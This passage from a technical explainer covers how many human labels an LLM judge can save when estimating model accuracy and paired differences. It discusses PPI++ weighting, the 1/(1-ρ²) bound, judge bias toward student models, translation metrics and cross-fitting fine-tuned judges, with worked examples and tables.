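Suppose a judge overrates every older model by 2 points and a new model, trained on the judge's answers, by 8. If the new model is right 60% of the time, the judge gives it 68%, and correcting with the older models' gap only lowers this to 66%. If the evaluator instead labels a random sample of the new model's own answers, the expected gap on that sample is the full 8 points, so the corrected estimate is centred on 60% regardless of why the judge favours the model.

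Tests with human or execution-based labels support this. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4's tendency to err in favour of its student was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 with different instructions, 18.7 with paraphrased answers, and 7.3 after an adjustment based on a held-out set. In Li's tests on coding agents, PPI++ intervals based on labels for both versions' current patches covered the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.4% with 160. Intervals from judge scores alone covered it 80% of the time.

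An evaluator with only a few labels can still use the past gaps. Tan and Zrnic suggest computing one interval from the new model's labels and another from the past gaps, then keeping their overlap. If the labels give a 95% interval from 42% to 64%, and the past gaps give the earlier 85% interval from 53% to 69%, the overlap runs from 53% to 64% and has at least 80% coverage. If the two intervals don't overlap, the judge is probably treating the new model differently from the old ones, and the evaluator should rely on the new labels.

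## How many labels a judge saves in a paired comparison

Reference labels for both models' answers on a random sample of items give a valid interval for A's lead without any judge. A judge is useful only to the extent that it narrows that interval. The gain is often small in real comparisons and depends mainly on the correlation between the judge difference $\hat D$ and the reference difference $D$.

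### The precision formula

PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$. With $n$ labelled items and a very large unlabelled set, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(D) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,\hat D) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)\right].$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(D,\hat D)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)$. Substituting that weight gives

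$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $D$ and $\hat D$. The labels alone give $\mathrm{Var}(D)/n$, so the judge makes $n$ labelled items worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$. Equivalently, the evaluator can reach the same precision with a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer labels.

In the worked example with 200 labelled items, the three standard deviations give a $\rho$ of about 0.58. The factor is 1.50, so the 200 items would be worth about 300 if the unlabelled set were unlimited. With $N$ unlabelled items, $\rho^2$ is replaced by the smaller $\rho^2 N/(n+N)$. For $N = 1{,}800$, the factor falls to 1.43, and the 200 items are worth about 286.

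| Correlation $\rho$ | Each labelled item is worth | Labels saved | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 1.19 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.58 | 1.50 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 81% | 56% |

A judge that overrates A by the same amount on every item still saves just as many labels, because a constant error doesn't affect $\rho$. Noise in the human labels, however, lowers $\rho$. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, calibrated judge scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, so a tuned correction could reduce the standard deviation of the estimated average by at most 4.3%. Each answer had only one rating, and no judge can predict the part of a rating that depends on which worker gave it. If such noise makes up half the variance of $D$, then $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, and even with a perfect judge, the labels would give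 at most the precision of twice as many labels without a judge.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator of one model's average score can use a judge to reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Here $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. They assume that the verdicts and labels are yes-or-no, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the estimator uses only the scores and not the content of the prompts.

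They then show that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the answers correctly. The most useful such judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. A judge that accepts every answer also agrees with the reference 90% of the time, but saves no labels.

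Comparing the judge's agreement rate to the model's accuracy makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If judging is easier, the judge can save more labels. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on MMLU, using one model's answers as the key for grading another's. It stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts with expert preferences, the factor stayed below two for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.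 These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

The limit of two does not apply to the difference between two models. Suppose A answers 92 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 90. The judge's answer key has 12 errors, all on questions that both models got right, so the judge wrongly rejects both answers to each of those questions. It makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the reference on 88% of each model's answers, which is below both models' accuracy, so it can at most double the value of the labels for either model's own score. But the errors cancel in the difference, so $\hat D_i$ equals $D_i$ on every item and $\rho$ equals 1, although real judges' errors rarely cancel completely.

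### Similar models leave the judge less to detect

Li derives how the gain for a difference compares with the gain for a single score. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two models' reference outcomes across items, and $r_e$ the correlation between the judge's errors on their answers. Write $\tau = 1/(1-\rho^2)$ for the factor by which the judge multiplies the value of the labels. Then

$$\tau_{\text{difference}} - 1 = (\tau_{\text{single}} - 1)\,\frac{1-r}{1-r_e}.$$

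The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, that its errors average zero whatever the two outcomes are, and that the outcome variance and the error variance are each the same for both models.

Two similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. On those items $D_i$ is zero, but the judge's separate errors on the two answers still add noise to $\hat D_i$. That noise shrinks only if the errors are correlated, for example because the judge misunderstands the task in the same way both times. Suppose the judge makes each label worth 1.5 labels when estimating one model's accuracy. If the correlation is $r = 0.6$ between the two models' scores and $r_e = 0.2$ between the judge's errors, the gain halves, and each labelled pair is worth only 1.25 pairs.

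Li estimated these factors for judges of several kinds of agents, assuming the best possible weight:

| Agents and reference labels | One agent's score | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web agents, expert labels | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Coding agents, software tests | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Airline customer service, database check | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Retail customer service, database check | 1.16 | 1.07 |

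For the coding agents, the median correlation was 0.62 between two versions' outcomes, but only 0.21 between judged and tested differences. With 80 labelled tasks, intervals from the test results alone averaged 14.9 percentage points wide. PPI++ narrowed the intervals by about 5%, to 14.2 points, while the basic correction, with its weight fixed at 1, widened them to 19.8 points. The judges of web agents were more useful, and PPI++ narrowed those intervals by 13%, from 15.8 points to 13.8.

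Two attempts to save more labels with the coding judges had limited success. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised the factor from 1.084 to 1.145, at three times the judging cost. Labelling more of the tasks where a judge gave the two versions different verdicts produced intervals 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than those from choosing tasks at random and using PPI++. All these judges were off-the-shelf models, so a judge trained for the task might save more labels.

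### How much annotation translation metrics save

Machine translation offers a broader test because researchers have human scores for many systems' translations of the same text. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses six datasets from an annual translation competition, with 11 to 17 systems each. For every pair of systems, it calculates the squared correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores, and it calls the average over all pairs the "Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio". A metric with a ratio of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human annotation on average.

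BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and MetricX is a neural network trained on human ratings. In repeated samples with 20 to 200 human-scored segments and 800 others that had only automatic scores, combining either metric with the human scores gave narrower confidence intervals than the human scores alone, but MetricX narrowed them much more. Coverage stayed close to the intended 95% for both. GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a score, gave very narrow intervals on its own, with only about 30% coverage. Combined with human scores, it gave intervals with close to 95% coverage that were still narrower than the human-only ones.

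The number of labels a metric saves depends on whether it follows the differences from one segment to the next, because the correction already removes errors in the averages. Researchers often choose a metric by checking whether its average score for each system matches the human average, which can be a poor guide to the saving. When Gao and colleagues ranked metrics by their saving ratio, the order differed substantially from rankings based on system averages. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human scores can save labels, because the weight can be negative.

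Their results also show why evaluators should keep pairing the items, even though the judge adds less to a paired comparison. Scoring the two systems on different segments would have raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, and the variance of the estimate that includes automatic scores by 11% to 167%. The increase is probably smaller with automatic scores because the metric already accounts for some of the variation between segments that pairing removes.

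### The cost of estimating the weight

The formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$ assumes that the evaluator knows the best weight. With few labels, the error in estimating it can cost more precision than the judge adds. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost exactly. For normally distributed data and an unlimited unlabelled set, PPI++ has a smaller variance than the labels alone only if

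$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

With 27 labelled items, the threshold correlation is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.20$, and with 102 it is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$. At a correlation of 0.20, the large-sample formula predicts a 4% saving, but with 27 items the error in the estimated weight cancels this saving. If the judge is useless, PPI++ multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/(n-1)$, an increase of about 4% with 27 items and 1% with 102.

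These figures apply when the evaluator estimates the weight from the same labels it adjusts. If the evaluator cross-fits the weight with two folds, each weight comes from half as many labels and the threshold rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, about 0.29 with 27 items and 0.14 with 102. At the median correlation of 0.21 for Li's coding agents, an evaluator would need more than 24 labelled tasks to gain anything without splitting, and more than 48 with two folds. The threshold should be lower with five folds than with two because each weight would use 80% of the labels.

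Graded differences between two models are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only rough guides, and the number of labels needed can be higher. Mani and colleagues tested the method on predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, for which the formulas put the break-even point at about 4 labels without splitting and 8 with it, but PPI++ began to reduce the error only at about 10 and 20 labels, respectively.

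An evaluator can't tell whether the judge helped by comparing the widths of the two intervals. Mani and colleagues show that when the evaluator estimates the weight from the same labels and then treats it as known, the usual variance formula always gives a smaller value than it does for the labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, these intervals covered the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone or from a cross-fitted weight. Estimating the weight without splitting the labels tended to give a point estimate with smaller error, so it may suit an evaluator who doesn't need an interval.

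Gao and colleagues ran simulations with occasional extreme scores and saw that, with few labels, the standard test based on PPI++ too often found a difference when there was none. They propose a permutation test that randomly reverses the signs of human and automatic differences together. This test avoids the normal approximation but assumes the differences are symmetric around their averages.

A small pilot can't measure precisely how many labels a judge saves. If 50 labelled items give an estimated correlation of 0.30, an approximate 95% interval for the true correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.53. With that interval, the judge might save anywhere from almost none of the labels to 28% of them.

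### Dividing labels between training and correction

If the evaluator also trains the judge on the labels, a single split forces a choice. Using more labels for training improves the judge but leaves fewer to correct it. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, find the best division. If $s$ of the $n$ labelled items go to training, the variance with a large unlabelled set is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D - \hat D^{(s)})}{n-s},$$

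where $\hat D^{(s)}$ comes from the judge trained on those $s$ items. This is smaller than the label-only variance only if the share of the variance of $D$ that the trained judge removes is greater than $s/n$. An evaluator who trains on a quarter of the labels therefore needs a judge that removes more than a quarter of the variance.

Ye and colleagues assume that the variance of the gap falls with the amount of training data $s$ as $a s^{-\alpha} + b$, where $b$ is the part that fine-tuning cannot remove. If $b$ is zero, the best share of the data to use for training is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or one third when $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $b$ is positive, the best share is smaller and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

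To compare this with cross-fitting, suppose the reference difference has a standard deviation of 0.60, as in the worked example, and the variance of the gap is $0.22 + 0.4/\sqrt{s}$. A judge trained on 160 items then has gaps with a standard deviation of 0.50. With 200 labelled items, unlimited unlabelled ones and a stable judge, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Items used to train each judge | Items used for correction | Fine-tuning runs | 95% interval (points) |
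|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | none | 0 | estimate ± 8.3 |
| Equal single split | 100 | 100 | 1 | estimate ± 10.0 |
| Best single split | 24 | 176 | 1 | estimate ± 8.1 |
| Two folds | 100 | 200 | 2 | estimate ± 7.1 |
| Five folds | 160 | 200 | 5 | estimate ± 7.0 |
| Ten folds | 180 | 200 | 10 | estimate ± 6.9 |

Cross-fitting does clearly better than any single split. Even the best single split barely improves on using the labels alone, and the equal split does worse than the labels alone.

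Most of that improvement comes from the second fine-tuning run. A single split would need about 255 labelled items instead of 200 to match the two-fold interval, so the second run saves about 55 items, or about 110 labels. Going from two folds to five takes three more runs and saves only about eight more items. More folds are worthwhile when the judge is still improving quickly with more data, or when refitting takes little compute, as with a calibration map.

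In tests on wine reviews, using a fine-tuned language model with the best single split required 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings for the same accuracy. These tests estimated one average rating, and it may be easier to predict a rating from a review's text than to predict which model did better from a pair of answers.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model to minimise the variance of its errors instead of the usual average squared error. Squared error includes any constant bias, which the correction removes anyway. This change reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%, and the advantage remained when they added cross-fitting. For a comparison of two models, the quantity to minimise is the variance of $D - \hat D$, which is unaffected by any error the judge makes equally on both answers. When labels were very scarce, however, prompting the model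 and then correcting it worked better than fine-tuning.
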